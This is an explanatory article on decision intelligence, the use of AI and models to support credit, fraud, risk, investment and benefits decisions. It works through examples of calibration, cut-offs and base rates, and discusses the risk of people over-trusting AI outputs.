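# Decision intelligence: AI support for high-stakes decisions in finance and government, and the risk of over-trusting it

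## What decision intelligence is and how an AI-supported decision is made

Decision intelligence is the practice of modelling how actions lead to outcomes and using those models, along with data, artificial intelligence (AI) and human judgement, to make decisions. Banks use it for loan approvals and fraud detection, manufacturers for supply chains, and retailers for prices and stock. Much of the software consists of decision-support systems, which inform or recommend a choice that a person formally makes. Some of it makes automated decisions, which take effect without a person deciding the individual case.

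Mistakes do the most harm in finance, public administration, intelligence work and war. An accurate model is not enough to prevent them, because people may follow it when it is wrong or ignore it when it is right.

### Where the term comes from

The idea of using computers to help managers make decisions is much older than the term "decision intelligence". Researchers at the Carnegie Institute of Technology studied how organisations make decisions in the late 1950s and early 1960s, and by the mid-1970s decision-support systems had become a research field of their own. In 1987 Texas Instruments completed one such system for United Airlines, which helped staff assign aircraft to gates, first at the airports in Chicago and Denver.

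Accounts differ on who founded decision intelligence. The phrase appeared in print as early as 1994. Lorien Pratt and Mark Zangari, of the software company Quantellia, later arrived at it independently, after interviewing hundreds of decision-makers about the problem they most wanted technology to solve. They first called their method "decision engineering". In the preface to *The Decision Intelligence Handbook* (2023), Malcolm and Pratt date the invention to 2010, while the handbook's first chapter gives 2008, the year of Pratt and Zangari's white paper. Zaimoglu, Pratt and Fisher (2023), in *Epistemological role of human reasoning in data-informed decision-making*, say only that the pair popularised the term.

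Microsoft's *Cassie Kozyrkov on how AI can be a leadership partner* (2025) instead credits the discipline to Cassie Kozyrkov, a statistician who was Google's chief decision scientist. In *Google’s ‘chief decision scientist’ explains why she left the company*, Jones (2023) describes her as helping to pioneer the field, which fits the dates better. She certainly spread it, and had trained more than 15,000 Google employees by the time of the GCP Podcast's *Decision Intelligence with Cassie Kozyrkov*. Her version adds the behavioural and managerial sciences to data science because, in her view, data scientists rarely learn how a decision-maker should frame a choice.

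The advisory firm Gartner defines decision intelligence more narrowly. Its *Bridge AI and Business Outcomes With Decision Intelligence Trends* (2025) describes the practice as understanding and engineering decision processes and improving their outcomes through feedback, and adds that it is "not just AI for decisions". TechTarget's *What is decision intelligence?* contrasts this with the wider market, where the name covers almost any set of tools that combines business reporting, AI and data science. Gartner also uses the term more broadly in its yearly predictions (Gartner, 2025), which describe combining data, analytics and AI into "decision flows" that support and automate complex judgements.

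Vendors use the label even more loosely. Pratt's *Link* (2019) already listed a dozen companies that identified themselves with it, including Mastercard. According to the handbook, some sellers focus on the technology and neglect people and process. Fintech News Switzerland reports that Gartner now ranks IBM, SAS and FICO (best known for credit scores) among the leading makers of "decision intelligence platforms".

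Adoption figures for decision intelligence are hard to interpret because no one has settled what should count. A third of organisations in Gartner's 2024 survey had put it in place, and Gartner expects AI agents to augment or automate half of business decisions by 2027. The handbook's claim that decision intelligence projects have saved or generated hundreds of millions of dollars comes from people who are paid to build them.

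### The parts of a decision

The competing definitions of decision intelligence largely agree on what a decision contains. An invented example, which will recur, shows the parts. A bank has lent $100 million to a single manufacturer whose orders have begun to fall. The bank's credit committee must decide whether to hedge the loan by paying someone else to bear some or all of the loss if the manufacturer fails to repay. The usual instrument is a credit default swap, a contract whose seller collects a regular premium and compensates the buyer if the borrower defaults.

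The committee first needs a list of options. It could leave the loan alone, buy protection on all or half of it, sell part of it to another lender, or ask the manufacturer for more collateral. Malcolm and Pratt found AI useful early on for this step because language models suggested actions and side effects that their clients had not considered.

The next step is to forecast the consequences of each option. Suppose a model puts the chance of default within a year at 6%. That estimate applies to only some of the options. Buying a swap leaves the chance of default roughly unchanged and moves the loss to the seller, who might also fail to pay. Demanding collateral may tie up assets that the manufacturer needs for other borrowing, and so change the chance of default. To show such effects, Malcolm and Pratt draw a causal decision diagram, with actions on the left, outcomes on the right and a chain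 of consequences between them. The diagram also includes "externals", which are factors outside the decision-maker's control. For the loan, these would include interest rates and demand for the manufacturer's goods, which affect its cash flow and therefore repayment.

The bank must then value each outcome. It has to weigh the premium against the loss it would suffer after recovering what it can, and give some weight to keeping the manufacturer as a client. A model can estimate several of these amounts. But the people who answer for the bank should decide how much it should pay, as a small and certain expense, to avoid a rare but ruinous loss, because that is a judgement about the bank's purposes.

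Unlike an opinion about the borrower, the choice itself commits resources. The handbook's first chapter cites Kozyrkov, who describes such actions as irrevocable allocations of resources.

The last step is feedback, in which the bank records the forecast, the choice and the reasons, and later compares them with events. Gartner (2025) also ends its five steps for putting decision intelligence into practice with monitoring and evaluating decisions. The bank can learn little from one result. If the committee buys protection and the manufacturer repays, the premium was no more a mistake than fire insurance on a house that did not burn. Some decisions also prevent the bank from collecting the evidence it needs to evaluate them. Whether or not it hedges, the bank will learn if this borrower defaults, but it never learns how an applicant it turned away would have repaid.

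### Why a forecast is not yet a decision

People use "decision" to mean two different things, which causes much confusion about AI support. The handbook's first chapter distinguishes "decisions that", such as deciding that a picture shows a cat or that the chance of rain tomorrow is 20%, from decisions to act in order to bring about an outcome. Statistics and AI have mostly dealt with the first kind. The 6% figure is a "decision that". Two banks could both believe it and rightly act differently, because a $100 million loss would cripple one but barely affect the other.

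People can also have a forecast in front of them without it influencing their decision. Kozyrkov gives the example of a hotel with an average rating of 4.2. Someone who already wants to stay there notices that 4.2 is more than 4.0, while someone who would rather keep looking notices that it is less than 4.5, so the rating drives neither choice. A credit committee can treat a forecast of 6% the same way, calling it low if the members value the client and high if they were already uneasy about the loan.

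Her remedy is to frame the decision before seeing the number. The decision-maker first commits to a default action (unrelated to a borrower's default), which is what they would do if they could learn nothing more. For the committee, this might be to leave the loan unhedged. The decision-maker then specifies what information would change their mind, and at what cut-off. Because that information will be incomplete, they set the cut-off by weighing the harm of wrongly abandoning the default action against the harm of wrongly keeping it.

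### The kinds of system involved

Four kinds of software are common in such decisions. The oldest is the scoring model, which takes a fixed list of facts about a case and returns a number that ranks it against others. Consumer credit scores work this way, and so do many banks' internal ratings of companies. Developers fit the model to the records of past borrowers. It is quick and treats similar cases alike, but it uses only the facts on its list. News of a cancelled order will not change the manufacturer's score unless one of those facts reflects it.

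A statistical forecast uses patterns in past data to estimate a future quantity or the chance of an event. The bank might use one to estimate next year's interest rates or default rates across the manufacturing sector. Such forecasts usually include a range around the central estimate.

A large language model (LLM) is an AI model trained on text. It can read documents, search, reason in words and give forecasts. It can go through the manufacturer's accounts, the loan contract and the trade press and write the committee a memo, or give its own probability of default, with reasons. It can use evidence that a scoring model has no field for. However, its reasons are also generated text, and it can give a fluent explanation for a poor estimate.

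Agents do more than produce text or numbers. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines them as software systems that include one or more AI models and take actions within an environment. The paper's example agent can browse the web, write documents and run code. A bank's agent might collect price quotes for the swap, draft the order and, with permission, place it. Malcolm and Pratt wrote in 2023 that language models do not simulate how actions lead to outcomes, but an agent that writes and runs code can now build such a simulation.

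One decision often combines several of these. The score feeds the sector forecast, an LLM quotes both in its memo, and an error in the score may look like an established fact by the time the committee reads the memo.

### From informing to acting alone

Any of these systems can make more or less of the decision. Gartner distinguishes three arrangements: decision support, where the person decides; augmentation, where the person and the machine decide together; and automation, where the machine decides. Deciding together can mean very different divisions of the work, so a division into four degrees is more useful.

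| Degree | What the software does in the loan case | What remains for the committee |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Reports a 6% chance of default, with the evidence | Comparing the options and choosing |
| Recommending | Proposes protection on half the loan | Accepting, changing or rejecting the proposal |
| Acting unless stopped | Gives notice that it will buy the protection at four o'clock | Noticing, and objecting in time |
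| Acting alone | Buys the protection and logs the purchase | Reviewing the purchase afterwards |

The largest step in the table is from recommending to acting unless stopped, because it changes what happens when a committee member is too busy or unsure to respond. The purchase doesn't happen if the system only recommends it, but it goes through if the system acts unless stopped.

Engineers have worked with such scales for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote operation of undersea vehicles. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) refined that scale in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* by splitting the work into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation. The stages are gathering information, analysing it, making a choice and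 carrying it out. The bank could fully automate the first stage and leave the choice to people. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also warn that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. A committee that used to read the borrower's accounts and now reads a summary has a different job, even though it still makes the decision.

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy for AI agents, based on the user's role. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares planning and tasks with the agent and can take over at any point. A consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads, and may have no direct way to take control. An approver hears from the agent only in specified situations that need consent, and an observer can only monitor. Feng and colleagues consider the operator level well suited to high-stakes expert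 work, where an agent's errors have serious consequences and accountability matters.

They also treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A very able agent can still be required to consult its user before every action. Autonomy is also different from the range of actions open to the agent, which depends on its tools. In the loan case, the bank can therefore limit the agent by requiring approval for each order or by withholding access to the trading system.

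The official degree of automation may differ from the real one. If the committee approves every recommendation without reading it, the software is in effect acting alone.

### Calibration and the Brier score

To decide how far to trust the 6%, the committee needs to know, among other things, whether the forecasts are calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The bank can check this only by collecting many loans that received roughly the same forecast. If the forecasts are calibrated, about 30 of 500 loans rated at 6% should default within the year.

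If 60 default, the model has probably understated the risk. If defaults were independent, luck would typically shift the count by only about five. But a recession makes many borrowers default at once, so a sound model can look poor after one bad year. A run of good years can likewise hide a bad model's flaws.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, rates forecasts with a single number. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, with an outcome coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

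Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

A lower score is better, and zero is perfect. For example, a model might estimate three borrowers' chances of default at 10%, 30% and 80%, and only the third borrower defaults.

| Forecast | Outcome | Gap | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 0.80 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.04 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.14, and dividing by three gives a score of about 0.047. Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25. If the third borrower had repaid, that squared gap would have been 0.64 and the score about 0.247, barely better than 0.25, because squaring penalizes confident errors heavily.

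Brier scores can be misleading for rare events. If 2% of a bank's borrowers default each year, a model that assigns every borrower a 2% chance of default is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.0196, close to the perfect score of 0. But it cannot help the bank decide which loan to hedge, because it does not distinguish between borrowers. A Brier score is therefore meaningful only when compared with the score of a simple model on the same cases, such as one that always predicts 2%. Scores from different publications may not be directly comparable, because Brier's original formula adds up the errors for every possible outcome, which doubles the score for a yes-or-no event.

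### Over-reliance and under-reliance

A good score describes only the model, and the benefit to the bank depends on how the committee uses each output. Over-reliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong, for example if the committee accepts a low figure that does not account for the manufacturer's cancelled orders. Under-reliance means rejecting an output when it is right, for example if the committee dismisses a correct warning about the manufacturer because it has known the chief executive for years.

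Zaimoglu and colleagues attribute over-reliance to people handing their slow, deliberate reasoning over to the machine. Over-reliance overlaps with automation bias, the tendency to favour automated advice over other evidence or to miss what the automation did not flag.

Either fault can be hard to establish when the model's output is a probability. Six in every hundred borrowers rated at 6% should default, so a default by the manufacturer would not prove the forecast wrong or the committee gullible. It is fairer to judge the members by whether they had information at the time that should have moved them away from the model's figure, and whether they used it. How often they agree with the model does not show whether they rely on it too much or too little. A committee that accepts 95% of a model's outputs may be relying on it sensibly if the model is nearly always right, and one that accepts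 60% may be rejecting the wrong ones.

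## Dividing the work between models and people in banks and hedge funds

How a financial firm divides decisions between software and people depends largely on how many it makes. A bank with thousands of applications for small loans cannot discuss each one in committee, and no single mistake will do it much harm. But it can spend days of staff time on a $100 million loan to a manufacturer. A hedge fund, which invests large sums for institutions and wealthy clients, has a different problem because it trades against rivals who have read the same news and can buy the same models.

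### Credit approval

For a small loan, a scoring model estimates the applicant's chance of default, and the bank can set two cut-offs for that estimate. Software approves applicants below the lower cut-off and declines those above the upper one. The rest go to an underwriter, an employee who examines the application and can ask for more evidence, such as payslips. The bank can lose most of the money it lends if the model scores a bad risk too low. Scoring a good risk too high loses the bank the interest it would have earned, and the applicant may go without a loan.

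An invented example shows where the cut-offs should go. Suppose 10,000 people each ask to borrow $10,000 for a year. The bank makes $500 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $6,000 on a default, after recovering part of the debt. An underwriter's review costs $100. The underwriters turn down half of the people who would have defaulted, but also a tenth of those who would have repaid. If p is the chance of default, the bank's average profit per applicant is:

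Automatic approval: 500 × (1 − p) − 6,000 × p

Review by an underwriter: 450 × (1 − p) − 3,000 × p − 100

Declining an applicant automatically earns nothing and costs nothing. A well-calibrated model sorts the applicants into five groups.

| Chance of default | Applicants | Profit per applicant, approved automatically | Profit per applicant, reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5,000 | $435 | $316 |
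| 3% | 2,000 | $305 | $247 |
| 6% | 1,200 | $110 | $143 |
| 10% | 800 | −$150 | $5 |
| 20% | 1,000 | −$800 | −$340 |

Automatic approval pays best for the first two groups, review for the next two and refusal for the last. Approval and review pay equally at a 4.9% chance of default, and review and refusal at 10.1%, so these are the exact cut-offs.

Moving the lower cut-off changes the underwriters' workload and the bank's losses. In every row of the next table, software declines the 20% group and approves any other applicant an underwriter doesn't review.

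| Groups sent to underwriters | Reviews | Defaults | Loss on defaults | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% only | 800 | 222 | $1,332,000 | $2,921,000 |
| 6% and 10% | 2,000 | 186 | $1,116,000 | $2,960,600 |
| 3%, 6% and 10% | 4,000 | 156 | $936,000 | $2,843,600 |

Adding the 3% group doubles the number of reviews and prevents 30 more defaults, which saves $180,000. But the extra reviews cost $200,000, and the underwriters turn away 194 people who would have repaid, which costs another $97,000. A bank that looked only at losses from defaults would choose the widest band, even though that band earns the least.

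This holds only if the underwriters use their own judgement. If they approve everyone in the 6% and 10% groups without reviewing them, total profit falls to $2,597,000. The bank would earn $2,917,000 if it employed no underwriters, approved the 6% group and declined the 10% group. Compared with that policy, careful review earns only about $44,000 more, and careless review earns $320,000 less. The underwriters may become less careful as the band widens, because they have less time for each case.

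Banks often start by automating a narrow set of simple cases and add more as the software proves accurate. Maik Taro Wehmeyer, whose company Taktile sells software for such decisions, describes this approach in *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?* (Mills, 2026). He warns that the share of cases handled without a person can rise while the system approves bad loans. The damage is easy to miss because borrowers may take months or years to default. Wehmeyer suggests also tracking approval rates and how often people override the software. However, overrides can also become less frequent because reviewers have stopped checking.

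Wehmeyer would keep fixed rules wherever the answer should never vary, such as a ban on lending to businesses in a particular country. AI agents are more useful for interpreting evidence, for instance when an applicant's finances are scattered across several documents or an invoice is in another language. An agent that misreads the invoice can feed a wrong income figure into a sound scoring model.

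American examiners also distinguish between software that decides and software that helps an underwriter. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework with four illustrative risk tiers. The OCC puts real-time credit decisions in the highest tier and AI-assisted underwriting in the second, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). The distinction holds only if the underwriter does real work, because the OCC does not count someone who only clicks "approve" as real oversight, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026).

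### Fraud and money-laundering alerts

A fraud model scores a card payment while the customer waits at the till. No employee can act that fast, so software has to allow, block or hold the payment by itself, and staff deal with disputed cases afterwards.

Even an accurate fraud model produces mostly false alarms, because fraud is rare. Suppose 1,000 of every million payments are fraudulent, and the model flags 90% of those and 1% of the genuine ones. It will flag 900 fraudulent payments and 9,990 genuine ones, so about 8% of its alerts are correct. A bank can handle that many false alarms if each alert triggers a text message asking the customer to confirm the payment. If an analyst had to investigate each alert, the bank would need a large staff, and the analysts would see so many false alarms that they might start dismissing correct alerts.

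A bank can usually undo a wrongly placed fraud hold, though the hold annoys the customer and sometimes causes a missed rent payment. It often can't recover money it has released to a thief. It therefore makes sense to let software place holds more freely than it lifts them. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists systems that release fraud holds among the higher-consequence uses that examiners may scrutinize more closely.

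Money-laundering checks leave more time for a person to decide. Software looks for suspicious patterns, such as a series of cash deposits just below the amount a bank must report, and raises an alert. An investigator then closes the alert or reports the customer to the authorities. If the investigator wrongly closes an alert, criminals can keep using their money and the bank may face a fine. A false alarm wastes the investigator's time, and an innocent customer may lose an account. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that Jessica Rusu, the chief data officer of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), has estimated that all financial crime costs the country roughly £15 billion a year.

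Banks also get much poorer feedback on money laundering than on card fraud, which cardholders report. Nobody complains about laundering the bank missed, and the bank may never learn what came of a report it filed. This makes it risky to have an LLM write up the case for the investigator. If the LLM leaves out one important transfer, the investigator may close the alert, and the file will still look complete. Wehmeyer thinks the industry should worry most about this kind of error, where an agent is wrong in a way that looks right.

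### Risk monitoring

After a bank makes a loan, its models keep estimating the risk. They may update the borrower's chance of default, flag that the borrower is close to breaking a loan condition, or estimate the bank's total losses in a recession. For the manufacturer, an LLM could also search the trade press each morning for news of cancelled orders. A risk officer reads the results and decides whether to take the loan back to the credit committee.

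A missed warning leaves the bank less time to act. Once the manufacturer has skipped a payment, protection will be far more expensive than it was when orders first began to fall, if anyone will sell it. False warnings can be expensive too, because the bank might buy protection it does not need, or cut a credit line the manufacturer relies on and help cause the default it feared.

Monitoring software leaves people with less control than it seems to, even though it only informs them. A bank with thousands of borrowers can examine only some of them closely, and the software largely determines which. The risk officer can reject a warning about the manufacturer, but may not examine the company at all if no warning appears.

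### How often banks let AI decide

The newest regulator survey is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), conducted with the FCA. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 firms that responded used AI and 80% had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Most agents recommended actions to people, who then made the decisions and carried them out. Fewer than 10% of firms had, or expected to have, agents that approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments.

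Legal 500 points out that the figures on agents come from the 105 firms that answered the full survey, so the 2% amounts to about two firms. Counting firms also gives a small lender the same weight as a very large bank, although the ten largest respondents accounted for 62% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material.

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) covers individual uses of AI, including older kinds of model. According to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*, results from 118 firms showed that 55% of uses involved some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous. This 2% is a share of AI uses, while the other survey's 2% is the share of firms that have a particular kind of agent, so the matching figures are not evidence that autonomy stayed the same.

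Banks expect to delegate much more decision-making to AI. *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (IT-Online, 2026) describes a survey of 300 banking leaders, of whom 299 said their banks used AI in credit and risk decisions and 76% expected autonomous decisions at scale by 2031. Nearly two-thirds would accept a model that nobody could explain if it outperformed an explainable one. The software companies SAS and Microsoft, which helped produce the survey, stand to benefit from the growth it predicts. The survey also counted conventional predictive models as AI, which makes the near-universal adoption less striking.

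American banks seem more cautious. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA survey* (2026) reports that they favour low-risk uses that support human judgement, such as document review and compliance testing, over autonomous decisions. The American Bankers Association also interviewed leaders of community banks, which may explain part of the difference.

Banks often buy the AI systems they rely on most. In the 2026 UK survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the highly material ones. Lewis Silkin reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding to oversee systems they built, but only 24% did so for systems they bought. At the remaining firms, an underwriter may have no colleague who can explain why a bought model gave an applicant a particular score.

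Some firms doubt that a person can usefully check every step an AI agent takes. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several participants at the Bank's meetings in late 2025 wanted risk managers to put more effort into testing whole systems, monitoring their results and limiting what those systems can do.

### Three designs for hedge funds

AIA Labs, a division that Bridgewater Associates set up in 2023, aims to build an "artificial investor" that equals or beats human experts at everything investors do (Bridgewater, *AIA Labs*). In July 2024 the firm launched a fund with almost $2 billion that uses machine learning as the main basis for its decisions. Basak (2024) reports in *Bridgewater starts $2 billion fund that uses machine learning for decision-making* that the firm had first tried the strategy with about $100 million of its main fund, Pure Alpha. Greg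 Jensen, who runs the new fund, said people would help with risk management, obtaining data and executing trades. He also acknowledged that LLMs make things up and do not understand greed, fear or the likely causes of events.

It is unclear how much this lets the software decide by itself. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report from November 2026, lists Bridgewater, Citadel, JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs among the firms that do not allow AI to decide trades by itself. Yet Bridgewater's risk notice allows for using AI tools "directly for investment and asset allocation decisions" once the firm has judged the use and oversight appropriate. Both accounts could be true if models produce the investment recommendations and a person approves the resulting trades. The protection would then depend on how often that person rejects a trade, which neither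 account reports.

Fundamental investment teams at Citadel, another large hedge fund, study companies and economies to choose investments. At a conference in October 2026, Citadel executives said they encourage these teams to use AI to challenge ideas and prepare for meetings. The teams are not supposed to use it to form the thesis, which is the argument for why an investment should pay off. Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance* reports that some Citadel teams have also built AI versions of themselves that carry out independent research.

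In Citadel's approach, analysts write down a thesis before they see the AI's objections, so they have something to compare the objections with. Kozyrkov's decision-makers similarly set their cut-off before they see the number. But an LLM can produce plausible objections to almost any investment, good or bad. The analyst still has to judge which of them matter, and may dismiss a correct one because the thesis is already written. The thesis is also less independent of the AI if the AI versions of the team gather the evidence it is based on.

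Man Group has expanded its use of AI as well, but its chief investment officer, Greg Bond, warned at the same conference of "cognitive surrender". The term comes from the researchers Shaw and Nave, who use it for adopting AI output with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. Bond argued that human judgement and collaboration remain essential because human behaviour ultimately drives markets. He is more enthusiastic in iCapital's *Can AI See What Investors Miss?*, where he describes how AI helps with research and creates new ways to test portfolios against simulated shocks. These uses help people consider more possibilities, and an unrealistic simulated shock does little harm if someone questions it before changing the portfolio.

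A few managers let AI make the final decision. The Daily Upside's *From Research Assistant to Portfolio Manager* describes an exchange-traded fund launched in summer 2026 by Ai Funds, whose in-house agent manages the portfolio autonomously. The company's chief executive, Tal Schwartz, says that in most of what the industry calls "AI-powered" investing, the AI suggests and a human decides.

### Bridgewater's test of document filtering

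Someone has to decide what is worth reading before an analyst can form or challenge a thesis. In June 2026, Bridgewater's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* tested whether LLMs could make that decision as the firm's investors would. The six tasks came from the investors' daily work and included judging whether a news article matters to US markets. Accuracy was the percentage of documents to which a model gave the label that the investors considered correct.

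The leading general-purpose models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, averaged about 50% when the prompt only stated the task. Bridgewater's experts then wrote detailed instructions and redefined some of the tasks. For example, news of a small company's stock market listing is relevant to finance but rarely interests an investor who bets on whole economies, so the experts split "relevant" into interesting and uninteresting. The best general-purpose model reached 78.2% with this help, just short of the 80% the investors needed to trust a system in their daily work.

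The researchers next tried fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on examples of the task. They began with labels from non-experts, many of which were wrong. Correcting them all would have taken too much of the experts' time, so the researchers trained a model on the flawed labels and used it to relabel the same documents. An expert then chose the correct label wherever the new one differed from the original. This method finds many errors with less expert time, but it misses any mistake the model has learned to repeat.

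Using the corrected labels, they trained Qwen3-235B, a model anyone can download, with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Their first attempt still fell short of 80% accuracy. Several changes to the training raised accuracy to 84.7% on documents not used in training. One change was to draw each training batch from a single task instead of mixing tasks, which improved accuracy by 12.1%. The finished model made 29.8% fewer mistakes than the best general-purpose model and cost about a fourteenth as much to run per task.

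The authors work for Bridgewater, which markets its investment management partly on its technology, and the study appeared in the news pages of Thinking Machines Lab, whose training service they used. They chose the tasks, and their colleagues defined the right answers. The fine-tuned model had also learned from many examples of those colleagues' judgments, while the other models received only instructions. The result supports the fairly narrow conclusion that a firm can teach a model preferences that its experts struggle to put into words. It does not show that the chosen documents lead to better investments. The newest model named in the study is GPT 5.4, and later models may do better.

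An accuracy of 84.7% also means that the model mislabels about 153 of every 1,000 documents. An analyst loses a few minutes when the model marks a dull article as interesting, but never gets the chance to catch the error when it filters out an important one. Accuracy counts both mistakes equally, so a fund would also need to know what share of the important documents gets through.

Filtering documents has also traditionally helped junior analysts learn. Morningstar's *How Active Fund Managers Are Using Generative AI* warns that AI is taking over such tasks just as firms need more people who can check its work. A fund could therefore become more productive for years before it notices a shortage of experienced reviewers.

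### How widely investment managers use AI

Estimates of AI adoption among investment managers vary widely. Morningstar reviewed about 3,200 investment strategies in 2026 and found meaningful AI integration at fewer than 20 firms, mostly those with a long history of quantitative investing, such as BlackRock and AQR. But in a February 2026 Mercer survey reported by The Daily Upside, 55% of asset managers said they had integrated AI into the investment process of at least one strategy, and 91% planned to use it more over the following year.

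The two figures conflict less than they appear to because Mercer and Morningstar used different criteria. A firm with fifty strategies can answer yes to Mercer's question if only one of them uses AI, and each firm decides for itself what "integrated" means. Morningstar looked for firms that use AI as a core part of their process. It searched text to find them, so it may have missed some that disclose little about their methods.

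Managers also have a reason to exaggerate their use of AI. Morningstar's reviews of more than 300 firms found that nearly all claim to use AI in some form. Yet a 2025 analysis by the European Securities and Markets Authority found that only about 145 of 44,000 UCITS funds (a type of EU-regulated fund open to the public) formally disclose it. Morningstar attributes the gap partly to "AI washing", in which firms present basic automation as AI, and partly to the lack of a clear regulatory definition.

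Most managers who pick investments by studying companies use a general-purpose LLM for the first round of research and leave the decision to people. Magallanes, a Spanish firm, compares the benefit to having several junior analysts available around the clock. Investors told S&P Global much the same in 2026, and even regular users said they still check AI output against established data. Ninety One, another asset manager, wants to learn where agents and human analysts each do better, so it is building agents that work alongside its analysts and simulate their assessments of the market.

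### Evidence of investment returns

Alpha, the return that general market movements don't explain, is the usual measure of an investor's skill. Bridgewater says its AI systems manage billions of dollars and generate alpha, but gives no return figures with that claim. Pure Alpha's 14.4% gain in the first half of 2024 doesn't show that they do, because people were still running nearly all of that fund and the new fund had not yet opened. Bridgewater also cites its AIA Forecaster, an LLM-based system that it says matched expert human forecasters, but accurate forecasts can still earn nothing if market prices already reflect them.

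Bloomberg's *Griffin Says GenAI Fails to Help Hedge Funds Beat Markets* (2025) quotes Citadel's founder, Ken Griffin, as saying that generative AI improves productivity but "just falls short" for finding alpha. Lichtenberg's *Billionaire Ken Griffin used to dismiss AI as ‘garbage’* (2026) reports that Griffin had changed his tone by May 2026. The change seems to concern productivity and jobs more than returns; The Deep Dive's *Citadel’s Ken Griffin Recasts AI Risk Inside High Finance* notes that the new remarks do not erase his earlier scepticism.

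Funds normally test a strategy by running it on historical data, and Morningstar gives two reasons why this works badly for generative AI. First, an LLM may give different answers to the same question, though a fund can reduce this problem by asking many times and recording every answer. The second problem, which is harder to deal with, is look-ahead bias, in which information from after the forecast date makes a model look more skilled than it is. For example, a model trained on text from 2024 may appear to predict which companies would do well in 2023 because its training data included the results.

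A record of live trading avoids that bias but can take decades to build. Suppose a fund really beats its benchmark by an average of 2 percentage points a year, and the gap typically varies by 6 points from year to year. By a common statistical standard, luck becomes an unlikely explanation once the average gap is about twice its standard error, which is 6/√T after T years. Setting 2 = 2 × 6/√T gives T = 36 years. A fund that beat its benchmark by 6 points a year, with the same variation, would need only four years. Bridgewater's machine-learning fund has been trading for less than two and a half years, and the firm has probably changed the fund's models more than once in that time.

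## Using AI in public administration and policy advice

The same error can do much more harm in a benefits office than in a bank. A business that one bank turns away can apply to another, but someone who loses a job has only one government to ask for unemployment benefit. That government can also fine them, keep their tax refund or take money from their wages.

Civil governments use AI for two kinds of work. Some systems score people to rank benefit claims by fraud risk, check eligibility, choose tax returns for audit or help child-protection staff decide which reports to investigate first. Others help produce the forecasts, briefings and reviews that officials rely on to make policy.

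A bad scoring rule makes the same mistake about thousands of people, who may know it is wrong but be unable to prove it. An invented fact in a briefing may appear only once, and the people affected by the policy may never see it. A department can estimate how often scores are wrong by checking a random sample of cases, but someone has to check every fact in a briefing.

### What a fraud flag means

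Benefit fraud, like card fraud, can be so rare that even a good screen produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 1% of 1,000,000 claimants commit fraud, and a screen catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of honest claimants.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Honest | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 58,500 | 941,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9,000 of the 58,500 flags, or about 15%, are correct. An official who knows only that the screen catches 90% of fraud may assume that a flagged claimant is 90% likely to be guilty.

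The harm depends on how officials use the flags. If caseworkers spend an hour reviewing each one, the reviews will occupy about 37 full-time staff for a year, and honest claimants will lose some time finding documents. If officials treat every flag as proof of fraud, they will punish 49,500 honest people along with 9,000 fraudsters.

Appeals correct this only if nearly all the wrongly accused claimants appeal. If half of them appeal and win, and none of the fraudsters do, the department's records will still list 33,750 confirmed frauds, of which 24,750, or 73%, are false. If developers retrain the screen on those records, it will learn to flag more people like those it wrongly flagged.

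It also matters whether the screen looks for fraud or for any incorrect payment. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports on a random sample of claims for Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit. Of these, 24% were incorrect, counting errors as small as 10p. At that rate, the same screen, if it looked for incorrect payments, would be right in 216,000 of its 254,000 flags, or 85%. But if only 1% of claimants were committing fraud, at least 96% of the people it flagged would not be fraudsters.

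### Screening and sorting claims in Britain

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits in Great Britain, uses one machine-learning model on a large scale against fraud. The model scores each request for an advance, a loan that new Universal Credit claimants can use to pay their bills until their first regular payment. Requests that score above a threshold go to a caseworker, and DWP holds the advance until the caseworker decides.

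Caseworkers don't see the score and aren't told that a model made the referral, and DWP mixes in requests from a control group. Because caseworkers don't know what the model predicted, it is hard for them to defer to it, and they have to judge the evidence in the claim.

The Department for Work and Pensions' own evaluation, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), found the model about three times as effective at finding fraud as random selection. This ratio does not show what share of flagged requests were genuine. If, for example, 2% of randomly chosen requests were fraudulent, about 6% of flagged requests would be, and the other 94% would be genuine. Flagged requests that a caseworker then approved were typically delayed by one day.

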